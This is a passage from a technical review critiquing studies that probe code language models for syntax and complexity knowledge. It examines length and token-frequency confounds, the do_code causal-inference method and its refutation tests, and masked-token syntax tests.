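GraphCodeBERT beats both untrained baselines by at least 35 points in every language. This is good evidence that training makes the tree easier to extract, the "computed" claim from the start of this report. But RoBERTa, whose listed training data are books and English Wikipedia, beats the same baselines by at least 29 points. So a model that was not trained on code shows more than four-fifths of the improvement. In Python and JavaScript, RoBERTa also beats CodeBERTa, a smaller model that was trained on code.

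Hernández López and colleagues take this to mean that RoBERTa understands some of the syntax of code. It may instead have learned patterns that transfer to code, such as pairing brackets and treating commas as separators. Either way, training on code accounts for only the last 6 or 7 points, and perhaps less, because CodeBERT and the other code models were trained on CodeSearchNet and their training data may have included some of the test programs.

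### How much the tokens give away

The word vectors are the table's most direct measure of token identity. They contain no information about how the program uses a word, yet a probe trained on them reaches roughly half of GraphCodeBERT's score.

This probably underestimates how much can be predicted from the tokens themselves. With word vectors alone, the probe gets the two adjacent tokens but not what comes before or after them. By layer 5, each hidden state also contains information about its surroundings, so the probe may be using a stretch of several tokens. A random network mixes in the surroundings too, but perhaps in a form that a linear projection can't separate. The missing baseline is a classifier that takes, say, five tokens on either side as input and uses no language model.

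However, keywords alone could not produce scores above 70. In Python, `if` identifies the label and first token of an if statement but not where its body ends, and the score requires both the start and the end.

In *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes*, Troshin and Chirkova (2022) compared a linear syntax probe with a baseline that used only token identity. The probe predicted a token's route from the top of the syntax tree (for example, "first child, second child, first child"), choosing among the 15 most common routes in Java methods. The baseline always gave the most common route for that token. The probe beat this baseline and was right about 99% of the time for CodeT5 and PLBART, a code model trained to restore corrupted text. But a token's position in the text is another cue to its route. Every Java method starts with a header that has a return type, a name and parameters in the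 same order, and many of the most common routes probably lead to those tokens.

They also masked parts of the code to see which parts mattered. Masking keywords made little difference on most of the eight tasks. Masking punctuation hurt performance most on all but one task, and brought PLBART down to about the level of BERT, a model trained on English, or below it. This suggests `if` and `while` matter less than one might expect, though PLBART may have inferred the masked keywords from their surroundings, since its training consisted largely of filling in missing tokens. Relying on punctuation is also not much of a flaw in Java, where braces and semicolons mark where blocks and statements end.

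### Is there a syntactic subspace?

The score was highest when the subspace had 64 to 128 dimensions, or 8–17% of the 768 available. Hernández López and colleagues infer that the models store syntax compactly.

The design of the probe could also produce this peak. Because the rows of B all have length 1, the probe can keep a direction or drop it but can't give it a small weight. With all 768 dimensions, B only rotates the hidden states and leaves every distance unchanged, including the parts that have nothing to do with syntax. A probe that could shrink unhelpful directions might not get worse as the subspace grows, and might peak at a different size.

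The subspace may also contain more than syntax. Kumar and colleagues' proof, described earlier, shows that a probe can give weight to a correlated cue even when the real property is available. Hernández López and colleagues did not test whether removing the subspace made the models' own predictions worse, so their results don't show that the models use it.

### The same bracket with different labels

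Researchers can weaken the token-identity cue by choosing labels that the token doesn't determine. In *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) labelled each token by the node above it in the tree, using 36 labels for Java and 33 for C and C++. An opening bracket, for example, gets one label in the condition of an `if` and another in a method call. They later extended the study to larger models.

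For most of the smaller models, the probe's score on this task rose with depth, and CodeT5's score peaked around layer 10 of 12. This pattern would be expected if the models need context to determine the label. A little context may be enough, though, because the token just before a bracket (`if` or a method name) often determines the label.

Their other tasks are about pairs. One asks whether two tokens belong to the same small subtree. Three more concern how statements are related:

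- control dependence, where one statement decides whether the other runs
- data dependence, where one uses a value that the other sets
- control flow, where one can run directly after the other

Ma and colleagues scored these tasks with Matthews correlation, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Scores on the subtree task exceeded 0.7 and were highest in layers 2 to 4. CodeBERT scored above 0.6 on control and data dependence, although its training included no data-flow graphs. All models did worst on control flow.

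Nearness could explain some of this, since tokens in the same subtree tend to be close together and the task definition does not match related and unrelated pairs for distance. The control-flow result counts against that explanation, because in code without branches each statement runs directly after the one before it. A probe that detected only nearness should therefore have done well on control flow, unless many of the unrelated pairs were neighbours too.

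A bigger concern is that some of the score may come from the probe itself learning the task. The probe combines the tokens of each statement with learned weights and then applies an MLP, and an MLP did very well even on Hewitt and Liang's random labels. Ma and colleagues compared the layers with the word vectors but reported no control task or untrained network to test for this.

StarCoder, with 15 billion parameters, and CodeLlama-7B had no clear advantage over models with 125 to 220 million. Ma and colleagues suggest that the larger models' hidden states contain so much other information that syntax is harder to find. This is plausible, since StarCoder's hidden states have 6,144 dimensions, eight times as many as CodeBERT's. But this difference also means that the comparison can't show which model has learned more about syntax.

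### A mostly negative result on small networks

*DeepCodeProbe* adapted the three lists to four much smaller networks that are not transformers. AST-NN and FuncGNN detect duplicated code, while SummarizationTF and CodeSumDRL write summaries of it. All four receive a syntax tree or a control-flow graph as input. The new lists contain each node's position, its children (or, in a graph, its links) and its label. These are the probe's accuracies in per cent:

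| Network | Position | Children or links | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AST-NN (C programs) | 8.7 | 8.6 | 8.7 |
| SummarizationTF | 13.8 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| CodeSumDRL | 41.6 | 33.9 | 28.1 |
| FuncGNN | 43.4 | 98.5 | 39.3 |

When the probe had to predict only whether a node has any children, its accuracy for AST-NN rose to 99.2%. It also identified 62.1% of plain node types. *DeepCodeProbe* concludes that small networks learn simplified patterns of syntax and don't need the full syntax for their tasks.

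The low scores are weak evidence that syntactic information is missing. AST-NN compresses its input into one fixed-size vector, and a probe with a single hidden layer has to list every node from it. The probe may fail even if the vector contains that information.

The high scores have problems too. FuncGNN receives the graph's links as input, so recovering them with a probe doesn't show that the network learned anything, and the study doesn't report probe accuracy for an untrained FuncGNN. The 99.2% score is for a yes-or-no question, but the study doesn't report the score for always giving the more common answer. CodeSumDRL scored 43.2% on the same question, which is worse than random guessing if each node is scored separately.

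### Reading complexity from a single vector

Other probes ask for one number about a whole function, and the most popular is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through the code. To calculate it, draw a node for each statement and an edge wherever one statement can run directly after another. With E edges and N nodes, the complexity is

M = E − N + 2

The six-line program from the start of this report has six nodes. It also has six edges, because the loop test in line 3 leads to both line 4 and line 5, and line 4 leads back to line 3. Its complexity is therefore 2. A shortcut for ordinary code is to count the decisions and add one.

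*What do pre-trained code models know about code?* (Karmakar and Robbes, 2021) introduced this probe and three others. Each probe used a linear classifier and 10,000 pieces of Java code, divided equally among the classes. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Model | Length (5 classes) | Complexity (10 classes) | Node type (20 classes) | Misspelled type (yes or no) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Random guessing* | *20.0* | *10.0* | *5.0* | *50.0* |
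| BERT, trained on English | 76.1 | 42.7 | 89.9 | 86.9 |
| CodeBERT | 68.2 | 41.4 | 89.5 | 93.9 |
| CodeBERTa | 70.4 | 40.8 | 92.6 | 90.1 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 71.1 | 46.7 | 85.5 | 97.2 |

The complexity probe was meant to test whether models encode the structure of code, and later studies adopted it for the same purpose. *Towards Efficient Fine-tuning of Pre-trained Code Models* (2023) uses complexity as its structural probe, and *Scaling Laws Behind Code Understanding Model* (2024) reuses all four of the original probing tasks.

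Complexity grows with length because each decision takes up at least part of a line and usually has a body of its own. A hundred-line function has room for dozens of decisions, far more than can fit in three lines. If the hidden state contains the length, a probe can use it to guess the complexity fairly well.

How closely cyclomatic complexity follows line count depends on the code. In one mature software library, *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* (2019) found about one decision for every four executable lines. The adjusted R² was very high, at 0.925, but the fitted line was forced through zero, which usually raises that figure. Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC*, examined 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions and found only a moderate linear correlation,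 because complexity varies more as functions get longer. An earlier version by Landman, Vinju and Serebrenik (2014) suggests that the very high correlations in other studies come mainly from totalling lines and decisions over whole files, since a file with more methods has more of both.

The probes work on single methods, so the moderate correlation is the relevant one. Length is a useful cue for them, but it leaves plenty of variation for a model to capture.

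### Does the probe add anything once length is known?

Software engineers have faced the same problem with their own metrics. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) recounts how most of a well-known set of metrics stopped predicting faults once El Emam and colleagues controlled for size. The standard test since then has been partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities agree after removing what a third explains. If p is the probe's prediction, c the true complexity and s the logarithm of the length, then

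r(p, c given s) = (r_pc − r_ps × r_cs) / √((1 − r_ps²)(1 − r_cs²))

where r_pc is the ordinary correlation between p and c, and so on. The logarithm stops a few very long functions from dominating the result.

Here is an invented example with two probes that look equally good:

| Correlation | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| prediction and complexity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| prediction and log length | 0.90 | 0.60 |
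| complexity and log length | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| **prediction and complexity, given log length** | **0.15** | **0.69** |

For probe A, the numerator is only 0.80 − 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.035. Probe A explains about 2% of the variation in complexity that length leaves unexplained, while probe B explains about 47%. Length alone has a correlation of 0.85 with complexity, which makes it a better predictor than either probe.

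For probes that choose between classes, the equivalent is to train one classifier on length alone and another on length plus the hidden state, then compare their accuracy. In both versions, it is best to include several measures of length. A hidden state may reflect the number of tokens, and if the researcher adjusts only for the number of lines, the remaining effect of token count can look like knowledge of complexity.

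Troshin and Chirkova came closest to this test. They used probes to predict the depth of the syntax tree, which also grows with length, and compared the probes with a linear regression on the number of tokens. The probes did better, with an average error of about 0.8 to 0.9 levels, but a nonlinear regression might have predicted depth more accurately from length.

### INSPECT and the length problem

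Karmakar and Robbes (2023), in *INSPECT*, expanded their first study to 15 tasks and eight code models, again with BERT for comparison. For nearly all the tasks, the probe saw one vector per Java method, taken from a special token that summarises the whole input. These are five of the tasks, with accuracies in per cent:

| Task | Random guessing | BERT | Best code model | Code models above BERT |
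|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 | 81.3 | 88.5 | 6 of 8 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 10 | 34.6 | 39.5 | 2 of 8 |
| Deepest indentation | 20 | 59.5 | 64.7 | 2 of 8 |
| Category of unfamiliar keywords | 10 | 54.0 | 79.2 | 8 of 8 |
| Two neighbouring tokens swapped | 50 | 51.4 | 71.2 | 7 of 8 |

While designing the tasks, Karmakar and Robbes noticed that a probe could predict complexity scores deceptively well by giving high values to all large methods. They therefore required the probe to predict the exact value, from 0 to 9, as one of ten classes. This makes rough guesses based on length less effective, but they still help because methods with a complexity of 9 are longer on average than methods with a complexity of 1. The probes' errors also look like rough guesses. The probes recognised a complexity of 0 much better than any other value, and for the other values they tended to overuse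 one low class and one high class.

PLBART provides a better argument. It was among the best models for length, at 86.7%, but had the lowest score for complexity, at 25.1%. Since its hidden states reveal length so clearly, length alone probably doesn't get a linear probe much above 25% on complexity. CodeBERT's hidden states reveal length slightly less well, yet it reaches 39.5% on complexity, so something else must contribute about 14 points.

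A probe could predict a program's cyclomatic complexity from a model's representations even if the model doesn't understand control flow. Complexity is the number of decisions plus one, so counting words such as `if`, `for` and `while`, along with a few operators, would give almost exactly the right answer. Two `if` statements give a complexity of 3 whether they are nested or consecutive, although Karmakar and Robbes describe the task as requiring knowledge of how code structures relate to one another.

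Another of their tasks does depend on the arrangement. NPath complexity counts the routes through a method, ignoring loop repetitions. Two `if` statements side by side allow 2 × 2 = 4 routes, while one inside the other allows only 3, and these values fall into different classes. The best code model, GraphCodeBERT, reached 35.4% on this task, compared with 29.0% for BERT and 10% for random guessing. Comparing only methods with the same length and number of decisions would show how much of this performance reflects arrangement.

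### Why an English model does so well

BERT came third of nine models on both the cyclomatic complexity and indentation probes, and three of the code models did worse than BERT overall. A model can learn most of what these two probes measure without training on code. BERT can register length in any text, and `if`, `for`, `while` and `else` are English words.

In INSPECT, Karmakar and Robbes draw a different but compatible conclusion, that code models represent structure surprisingly badly. They also point out that if the probes rely on length, the models encode even less structure than their scores suggest. Reliance on length could therefore undermine the claim that code models encode complexity, but not INSPECT's conclusion.

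However, BERT may have had an advantage in INSPECT because its training included judging whether two sentences belong together, which trained its summary token to represent a whole input. CodeBERTa's training had no such task. When Troshin and Chirkova averaged the hidden states of all tokens instead of using a summary token, BERT did worse than every code model on tree depth. The two studies used different tasks, so this comparison isn't conclusive, but some of BERT's success in INSPECT may be due to probing the summary token. Testing an untrained BERT would have helped to separate the effect of training on English from that of the architecture.

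The code models did much better than BERT once Karmakar and Robbes removed an easy cue from the task. In the 2021 study, BERT identified 89.9% of node types, but the probe could memorise which words go with which type. For INSPECT, they replaced this task with one that tests the probe on keywords not seen in training. For example, the probe might learn from `int` and `double` that they are basic types and then have to classify `float`. All eight code models beat BERT, the best of them by 25 points. But the scores were highest in the earliest layer, which suggests that the models have learned which keywords are alike more than how a program uses them.

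Swapping two neighbouring tokens, as in `int = foo 4;` for `int foo = 4;`, leaves the length and word counts unchanged. BERT was barely better than chance at detecting such swaps, while CodeBERT reached 71.2% and GraphCodeBERT 69.4%. The other six code models scored between 50% and 55%. The two high scores are better evidence of knowledge about code than any of the complexity scores, but it is knowledge of which tokens normally follow one another, which need not involve a tree. CodeBERT's training also included a similar task, detecting tokens that another program had replaced.

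## Adjusting for code length with a structural causal model: the do_code study

Code length complicates studies of a model's output as well as studies of its hidden states. If a model makes a small error on every token, its total error is larger on long programs, and any kind of code that tends to be long will look hard to predict. Statistical adjustment can address this by comparing programs of similar length, but the choice to adjust for length has to be justified by a causal graph. In *Toward a Theory of Causation for Interpreting Neural Code Models*, Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023) proposed do_code, a method for code models that begins by drawing such a graph. It is named after the notation do(...) for an intervention.

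In their best-known result, Palacio and colleagues found that a model's errors seemed to be distributed quite differently on buggy and corrected code, but that the estimated effect of the bugs was almost zero after adjustment. They concluded that the difference was spurious and that confounders, especially length, had produced it. The near-zero effect may well be right, but the study's own tables suggest that length had little to do with it.

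### From a graph to a tested estimate

The method has four steps:

1. Draw the graph. The treatment T is whatever the researcher wants to vary, such as whether the code contains a bug. The outcome Y is how well the model predicts the code. The confounders Z are properties that might influence both. Palacio and colleagues list sixteen, including lines of code, cyclomatic complexity and the number of loops, and their main example uses the number of tokens.
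2. Identify the effect. The graph determines which variables to adjust for. The usual rule, the back-door criterion, requires a set of variables that blocks every path between T and Y that begins with an arrow into T. None of these variables may be a consequence of T.
3. Estimate the effect from the data.
4. Try to refute the estimate by changing the data or the graph and checking whether the estimate responds as it should.

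The second step produces the adjustment formula. Suppose Z influences both T and Y, and T influences Y. In data that a researcher has merely collected, the outcomes of the cases with T = t are distributed as

p(Y | t) = Σ_z p(Y | t, z) p(z | t)

The confounding comes from the weights p(z | t). If buggy code is usually long, the average for buggy code is mostly an average over long code.

An intervention sets T to t in every case, whatever the value of Z, and so deletes the arrow from Z to T. Z keeps its ordinary distribution p(z), because changing T does not change the causes of T. Y also responds to T and Z just as it did before, so p(Y | t, z) stays the same. Replacing the weights gives

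p(Y | do(t)) = Σ_z p(Y | t, z) p(z)

In an invented example, a model's loss, which measures its prediction error, is 2.0 on short code and 4.0 on long code, whether or not the code is buggy. The example has equal numbers of buggy and fixed methods.

| | Short (loss 2.0) | Long (loss 4.0) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buggy | 20% | 80% | 3.6 |
| Fixed | 80% | 20% | 2.4 |
| Either, after adjustment | 50% | 50% | 3.0 |

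The raw gap between buggy and fixed code is 1.2. Half of all the methods are long, so the adjustment formula weights short and long code equally in both groups. Both averages become 3.0 and the gap disappears. This adjusted gap is the average treatment effect:

ATE = E[Y | do(T = 1)] − E[Y | do(T = 0)]

Few methods would match on all sixteen confounders, so researchers often combine the confounders into a propensity score, the probability that a case with those properties belongs to a given treatment group. In the example, a long method has a 20% chance of being fixed and a short one an 80% chance. Weighting each fixed method by the inverse of its score counts each long one 5 times and each short one 1.25 times. In a hundred fixed methods, the 20 long ones then count as 20 × 5 = 100 and the 80 short ones as 80 × 1.25 = 100, which is the even mix that the formula requires.

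For treatments with two values, do_code pairs treated and untreated methods that have similar scores. For numerical treatments, such as the number of layers, it uses linear regression and takes the slope as the effect.

### What the scenarios found

Palacio and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs (a more elaborate recurrent type) and GPT-2-style transformers on Java methods. They measured the loss on each method and the average probability that a model gave to the correct token in each of ten categories, such as loops and operators. Six of their seven scenarios, labelled A to F, used these models. The seventh masked parts of the syntax tree, so the next section covers it with the masked-token tests.

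Scenarios A and B compare groups of programs, so the association is a Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The other scenarios use ordinary correlations. Each cell below gives the figures for the recurrent network, the GRU and the transformer, in that order.

| Scenario | Treatment | Association with loss | Estimated effect on loss |
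|---|---|---|---|
| A | buggy or fixed code | 0.73, 0.23, 0.67 | −0.0003, −0.00002, −0.0002 |
| B | deleting comments | 0.18, 0.22, 0.25 | 0.0023, 0.00003, 0.0026 |
| C | edits between type II clones | 0.45, 0.60, 0.45 | 0.63, 0.87, 0.56 |
| D | edits between type III clones | −0.06, 0.14, −0.14 | −0.10, 0.11, −0.27 |
| E | number of layers | not given, −0.09, −0.49 | not given, −0.0058, −0.0124 |

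Clones are pairs of methods that do the same thing. Type II clones differ only in details such as names, types, literal values, layout and comments, while type III clones have larger differences. Scenario F varied the number of units in each layer, and this number had a weak negative correlation with the GRU's loss (−0.08).

Palacio and colleagues drew these conclusions:

- Bugs do not appear to influence how well the models predict code, despite the strong association. In the transformer and the simple recurrent network, loss correlated with the number of tokens at 0.87–0.88, so they proposed length as the confounder.
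- The effect of comments is uncertain, because the estimates changed under the refutation tests.
- Type II differences between programs do influence loss, but type III differences have no consistent influence.
- The number of layers correlates strongly with how well the transformer predicts some tokens, but the estimated effects are close to zero, which they took as proof of confounding.
- The number of units has no effect on how well the GRU predicts individual tokens.

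Palacio and colleagues also concluded that the models have a better statistical grasp of syntax than of semantics. This claim depends little on the causal analysis and mainly on which categories of token the models predicted best. They predicted brackets, parentheses and semicolons best, but these were also the most common tokens in all four Java datasets. Palacio and colleagues acknowledge that frequency partly explains the differences between categories.

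### A distance of 0.67 and an effect of −0.0002

The objections from here to the end of the discussion of clones come from this report's analysis of the study's tables and design, not from Palacio and colleagues. The most basic objection is that the two numbers for buggy code are in different units. The study compares an unadjusted distance between distributions with an adjusted difference in average loss. In the invented case, both the unadjusted gap of 1.2 and the adjusted gap of 0 are differences in average loss. The study's tables do not include the unadjusted difference in average loss, which may also have been about 0.0002.

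A large Jensen-Shannon distance does not necessarily rule that out, because Palacio and colleagues describe calculating the distance after bootstrapping. Bootstrapping draws many random samples from the same data, with repeats allowed, and computes a statistic such as the mean for each sample. The spread of those means reflects uncertainty about the average, and it shrinks as the dataset grows, even if individual programs vary just as much.

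Suppose two groups each contain 64,722 methods, the size given for the study's collection of buggy code. Losses have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the averages differ by 0.008. The two distributions of losses are almost identical, with a distance of about 0.003. But the bootstrapped means have a standard deviation of only 1/√64,722, or about 0.004, so their distributions are two standard deviations apart and the distance between them is about 0.7. If the study bootstrapped the mean, a tiny difference in average loss could therefore produce a figure like 0.67.

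The type III clones support this explanation. Palacio and colleagues say that the order of the methods in each pair is arbitrary, so the first methods and the second methods should have similar losses. Yet the bootstrapped distances between these two groups were 0.3, 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0 in four of the models. A distance of 1.0 between the losses themselves would mean that the two groups' losses did not overlap.

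The same mismatch appears at the level of tokens. For the transformer's predictions of operators with and without comments, the distance was 0.998 and the estimated effect was 0.008. (The later version of the paper lists 0.002 in its table, apparently because it subtracted the distances from 1. The table in an earlier version by Palacio, Cooper and colleagues (2023) has 0.998.)

### How much could length confound?

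Code length confounds the comparison only if it influences both the loss and whether the code is buggy, and the correlation of 0.87 concerns only the loss.

Part of that correlation may be arithmetic, because Palacio and colleagues define loss as a sum over tokens, and a sum grows as tokens are added. They also padded or cut every input to 300 tokens. If they instead averaged the loss over the padded input, short methods would still have low losses, because padding is easy to predict. Dividing the loss by the number of real tokens would remove this effect. However, the correlation was only 0.36 for the GRU, so arithmetic cannot be the whole explanation unless that model's loss per token varied much more.

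The data do not meet the other half of the requirement, because the buggy and fixed methods are similar in length. Palacio and colleagues compared their token counts and found a Jensen-Shannon distance of only 0.06. In the invented case, where 80% of buggy code and 20% of fixed code is long, the distance is 0.53. With a distance near 0.06, those shares would be roughly 54% and 46%, and the raw gap would fall from 1.2 to about 0.16. The other measured properties also differed little between the groups.

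This is not surprising, since the data pair each buggy method with its corrected version. The correction leaves most properties of a method unchanged, including its purpose and project, so the two versions are well matched before any adjustment.

Pairing each buggy method with its correction makes the near-zero effect more believable, but the effect is measured on average loss over whole methods. A correction may change only a few tokens, and the loss on the many unchanged tokens would hide a difference on those few. Palacio and colleagues say their finding challenges earlier work on how predictable buggy code is. A better test would compare the loss at the location of the bug.

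### Adjusting for a consequence of the treatment

The comments scenario has a different problem. Palacio and colleagues made the uncommented group by deleting the comments from the same Java methods, so every method appears in both groups. Because the researchers decided which versions had comments, nothing about a method could influence whether it had them. This report calls such a change an input edit, and the ordinary difference between the two versions already measures the effect of deleting the comments.

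Adjusting for token count can make this comparison worse, because deleting comments also reduces the number of tokens. Token count is then a consequence of the treatment, and the back-door criterion excludes such variables from the adjustment set.

If a method has 100 tokens of code and 50 tokens of comments, and every token adds 2 to the total loss, deleting the comments reduces the loss from 300 to 200, an effect of −100. Adjusting for token count means comparing the commented method with an uncommented method of the same length, which has 150 tokens of code. Both have a loss of 300, so the adjustment reduces the effect that the researcher wanted to measure to zero.

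This may not have happened much in the actual data. The distance between the token counts of the commented and uncommented versions was only 0.07, so most comments were probably short. But the padding and cutting could also introduce a distortion, because deleting comments from a long method brings more of its code within the 300-token limit, and the model is then scored on different code.

A simple way to test whether comments help a model predict code is to measure the loss only on code tokens that appear in both versions. Adjusting for length would make sense if researchers compared files that programmers wrote with and without comments, as in the example near the start of this report.

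### Why 0.725 and 0.018 can both be right

For the number of layers, the inference to confounding again depends on comparing different units. In the transformers, the number of layers had a correlation of 0.725 with the average probability of the correct bracket, parenthesis or semicolon, and the estimated effect was 0.018. A correlation has no units, whereas a regression slope is a change in the outcome per unit of treatment. Without any confounding, the two are related by

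slope = correlation × (standard deviation of outcome / standard deviation of treatment)

The transformers had 6, 12 or 24 layers. If each size contributed equally to the data, the standard deviation of the layer count is about 7.5. A correlation of 0.725 then gives a slope of 0.018 per layer if the outcome has a standard deviation of about 0.19, an unremarkable spread for a probability.

If 0.018 is the change per layer, the effect is also sizable, because going from 6 layers to 24 raises the average probability by 18 × 0.018 ≈ 0.32, or about 32 percentage points. The number looks close to zero only because it covers a single layer.

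Code length could not have confounded this result, because the length of a Java method does not affect how many layers researchers give a network. If they tested every network on the same methods, the code was equally long at each layer count. Differences between the networks are a bigger concern. Three transformer sizes provide very few independent cases, however many methods each is tested on, and chance differences in training could affect the slope.

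The conclusion about units is better supported. The GRUs had 512, 1,024 or 2,048 units per layer, and the estimated effect of each additional unit on brackets, parentheses and semicolons was −0.000005, which adds up to less than one percentage point over the full range.

### The clone effects depend on the graph

The effects for type II clones (0.63, 0.87 and 0.56) are the study's main evidence that code models are sensitive to superficial changes in syntax. Here the treatment is the edit distance between two clones (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other), and the outcome is the difference in loss. The effect is a slope, so its size is not directly comparable with the effect of fixing a bug.

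One refutation test, which simulates a hidden confounder, reduced the three effects to 0.30, 0.43 and 0.27, roughly half their original size. Palacio and colleagues still describe the estimates as stable, although they say elsewhere that this test should not change an estimate drastically. They had too little data to run two of the other tests; the type II collection has only 666 methods.

The estimates changed far more when Palacio and colleagues treated token count as an instrumental variable, which assumes that it influences the outcome only through the treatment. The effects fell to 0.0008, 0.0018 and 0.0017, between 300 and 800 times smaller. The assumption is doubtful, since elsewhere in the study they treat token count as a direct influence on loss. The smaller estimates are therefore no more trustworthy than the larger ones, and Palacio and colleagues say that their graphs with instrumental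 variables were not robust. Even so, the estimated size of the effect depends on which graph a reader accepts.

The study's introduction also describes this as an effect of clones in the training data, but the clones were in the test data, and the models had been trained on a separate collection. At most, the result shows how a trained model responds to different versions of a program.

### What refutation tests can detect

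Palacio and colleagues used four refutation tests.

| Change | Expected result | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Add a random variable as a confounder | same estimate | an unstable estimation method |
| Replace the treatment with random values | zero | a method that finds effects in noise |
| Remove a random part of the data | same estimate | dependence on a few cases |
| Simulate a hidden confounder | similar estimate | sensitivity to a confounder of the chosen strength |

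None of the tests can show that a researcher has left out a real confounder. In the invented case, the true effect of bugs is zero, but a researcher who forgets to adjust for length would estimate it as 1.2. That estimate would pass all three tests. Adding a random variable or removing half of the data leaves it at 1.2, and replacing the "buggy" and "fixed" labels with random ones gives an effect of zero, as it should.

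The fourth test shows how far the estimate would move if there were a hidden confounder whose strength the researcher chooses. It does not find hidden confounders either, so the halving of the clone effects does not prove that one exists.

The tests cannot detect when a study has adjusted for a consequence of the treatment. In the comments example, the mistaken estimate of zero would stay at zero if researchers added a random confounder, randomized the treatment labels or used a smaller sample.

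The estimated effect of deleting comments failed when a random variable was added, falling from 0.0023 to 0.0011 in the simple recurrent network and from 0.0026 to 0.0015 in the transformer. Palacio and colleagues suggest that hidden confounders were responsible, but it is more likely that the estimates were mostly noise, because a random variable contains no information about hidden confounders but can change which methods are paired with each other. Random treatment labels alone gave effects of 0.0006 in both models.

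The earlier version took stable estimates to mean that the causal graphs were accurate, which goes too far. The later version says that a graph can be accepted or rejected by testing whether it fits the data, and that all the proposed graphs were accepted. However, the basic graph connects every pair of variables, with arrows from Z to T, Z to Y and T to Y. It doesn't require any two variables to be independent, so no dataset could contradict it.

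### Stated limits and later work

Palacio and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of their explanations depends heavily on the causal graph. Their method does not discover causes, so users must supply the treatments and possible confounders from their own knowledge. The confounders and token categories chosen for Java might not suit other languages, such as functional languages, and some tokens belong to several categories at once. These warnings are fair, but they apply more to future uses of the method than to the six scenarios.

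The group has since extended the method in *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Garryyeva and colleagues, 2026). They add steps for choosing and checking the graph and apply the result, CausalSE, to software research in general. They warn that hidden influences such as a developer's experience can bias an estimate, and that one missing or reversed arrow in the graph can change which variables need adjustment.

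Their example tests whether different prompts help GPT-3 complete about 2,900 pieces of code. The control prompt contains part of a function. One alternative gives only the function's name and parameters, and another adds the partial code and a description. The outcome is an edit distance, so a positive effect means worse predictions. The table shows estimates from four statistical methods, with p-values in brackets.

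| Method | Name and parameters only | Partial code and description |
|---|---|---|
| Matching on propensity scores | 0.0042 (0.42) | −0.0098 (0.29) |
| Grouping by propensity score | 0.0090 (0.001) | −0.0083 (0.001) |
| Weighting by propensity score | 0.0090 (0.001) | −0.0083 (0.001) |
| Instrumental variables | 0.14 (0.001) | 0.14 (0.001) |

Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues conclude that the prompts had no statistically significant effect and that confounders explain the apparent improvement from longer prompts. Only the matching results support the first conclusion, and a non-significant result is not evidence of no effect. The grouping and weighting estimates were small but significant in both comparisons. The researchers also considered these two methods more robust, because adding a random variable changed the first matching estimate from 0.0042 to 0.0090 but left the grouping and weighting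 estimates almost unchanged.

The claim about confounding is weak for the same reason as in the comments scenario. The researchers tried all three prompts on each code snippet, producing about 8,770 results. A snippet's length therefore could not determine which prompt it received, so the simple difference in results between prompts was already a fair estimate of their effect.

In a 2026 position paper, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues describe causal interpretations that go beyond the evidence as a recurring problem in research on language models.

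*LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (2025) instead changes length and similar properties directly to study their influence on models that detect security vulnerabilities. It alters programs and measures how well the resulting changes in 23 code metrics predict changes in a model's answers. The metric changes explained 42% of the variation in answer changes for UniXcoder, 38% for PDBERT and 25% for LineVul, but almost none for the larger models CodeGen 2.5 and StarCoder 2.

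These figures come from real changes to the input, so they don't depend on having measured every confounder. But it is hard to change one metric without changing others, and the edited code may be unlike anything in the training data. The study suggests that the larger models have near-zero results either because they may analyse code in a more sophisticated way or because they may rely on simple features that the 23 metrics do not include.

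## Masked-token tests of syntax and the effect of token frequency

In a masked-token test, part of a program is hidden and the model must restore it. BERT-style models such as CodeBERT are trained this way, usually with about 15% of the tokens hidden, so the test needs no probe and measures the model's own output. The main surface cue is token frequency, since a model can guess common tokens without using syntax. Frequency can also make a model's knowledge harder to detect, because a model that has learned the grammar well may still fail to guess a rare operator.

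Two studies gave masked-token tests to the same version of CodeBERT and came to opposite conclusions. Velasco, Palacio and colleagues (2024), in *Which Syntactic Capabilities Are Statistically Learned by Masked Language Models for Code?*, found no causal evidence that the models learn syntactic structures with acceptable confidence. Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, concluded that code models even learn part of what programs mean.

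### Hiding one kind of syntax at a time

Velasco and colleagues call their method SyntaxEval. They tested CodeBERTa, with 84 million parameters, and a CodeBERT trained only to fill gaps, with 125 million. From 50,000 pieces of Python that programmers had added to popular GitHub projects during 2022, they sampled about 8,000. For each snippet and each type of node in the syntax tree, the procedure is as follows:

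1. Find the nodes of that type and hide the tokens associated with them.
2. Let the model fill the gaps.
3. Parse the result, list the nodes of its tree and compare the list with the original program's.
4. For the control, hide the same number of tokens at random positions instead. Do this in 20 different ways and average the scores.

One of their three scores is Jaccard similarity, the number of items the two lists share divided by the number of items in either. CodeBERTa averaged 0.78 with syntax masks and 0.88 with random ones, and CodeBERT averaged 0.76 and 0.84.

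Velasco and colleagues then estimated average treatment effects, adjusting for seven covariates: parsing errors, tree height, number of nodes, whitespace, lines of code, cyclomatic complexity and number of tokens. They expected positive effects if the models had learned syntax. Nearly all were negative, as these effects on Jaccard similarity show.

| Hidden node type | CodeBERTa | CodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
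| `for` statement | −0.269 | −0.101 |
| `while` statement | −0.200 | −0.096 |
| comparison | −0.186 | −0.027 |
| `if` statement | −0.163 | −0.118 |
| string | −0.156 | −0.168 |
| `if` clause inside a list expression | −0.070 | −0.040 |
| `for` clause inside a list expression | −0.059 | −0.053 |
| identifier | +0.016 | −0.075 |

They concluded that syntactic features do not guide the models' predictions, and contrasted this with the syntactic subspace described in *AST-Probe* and with Ahmed and colleagues' findings.

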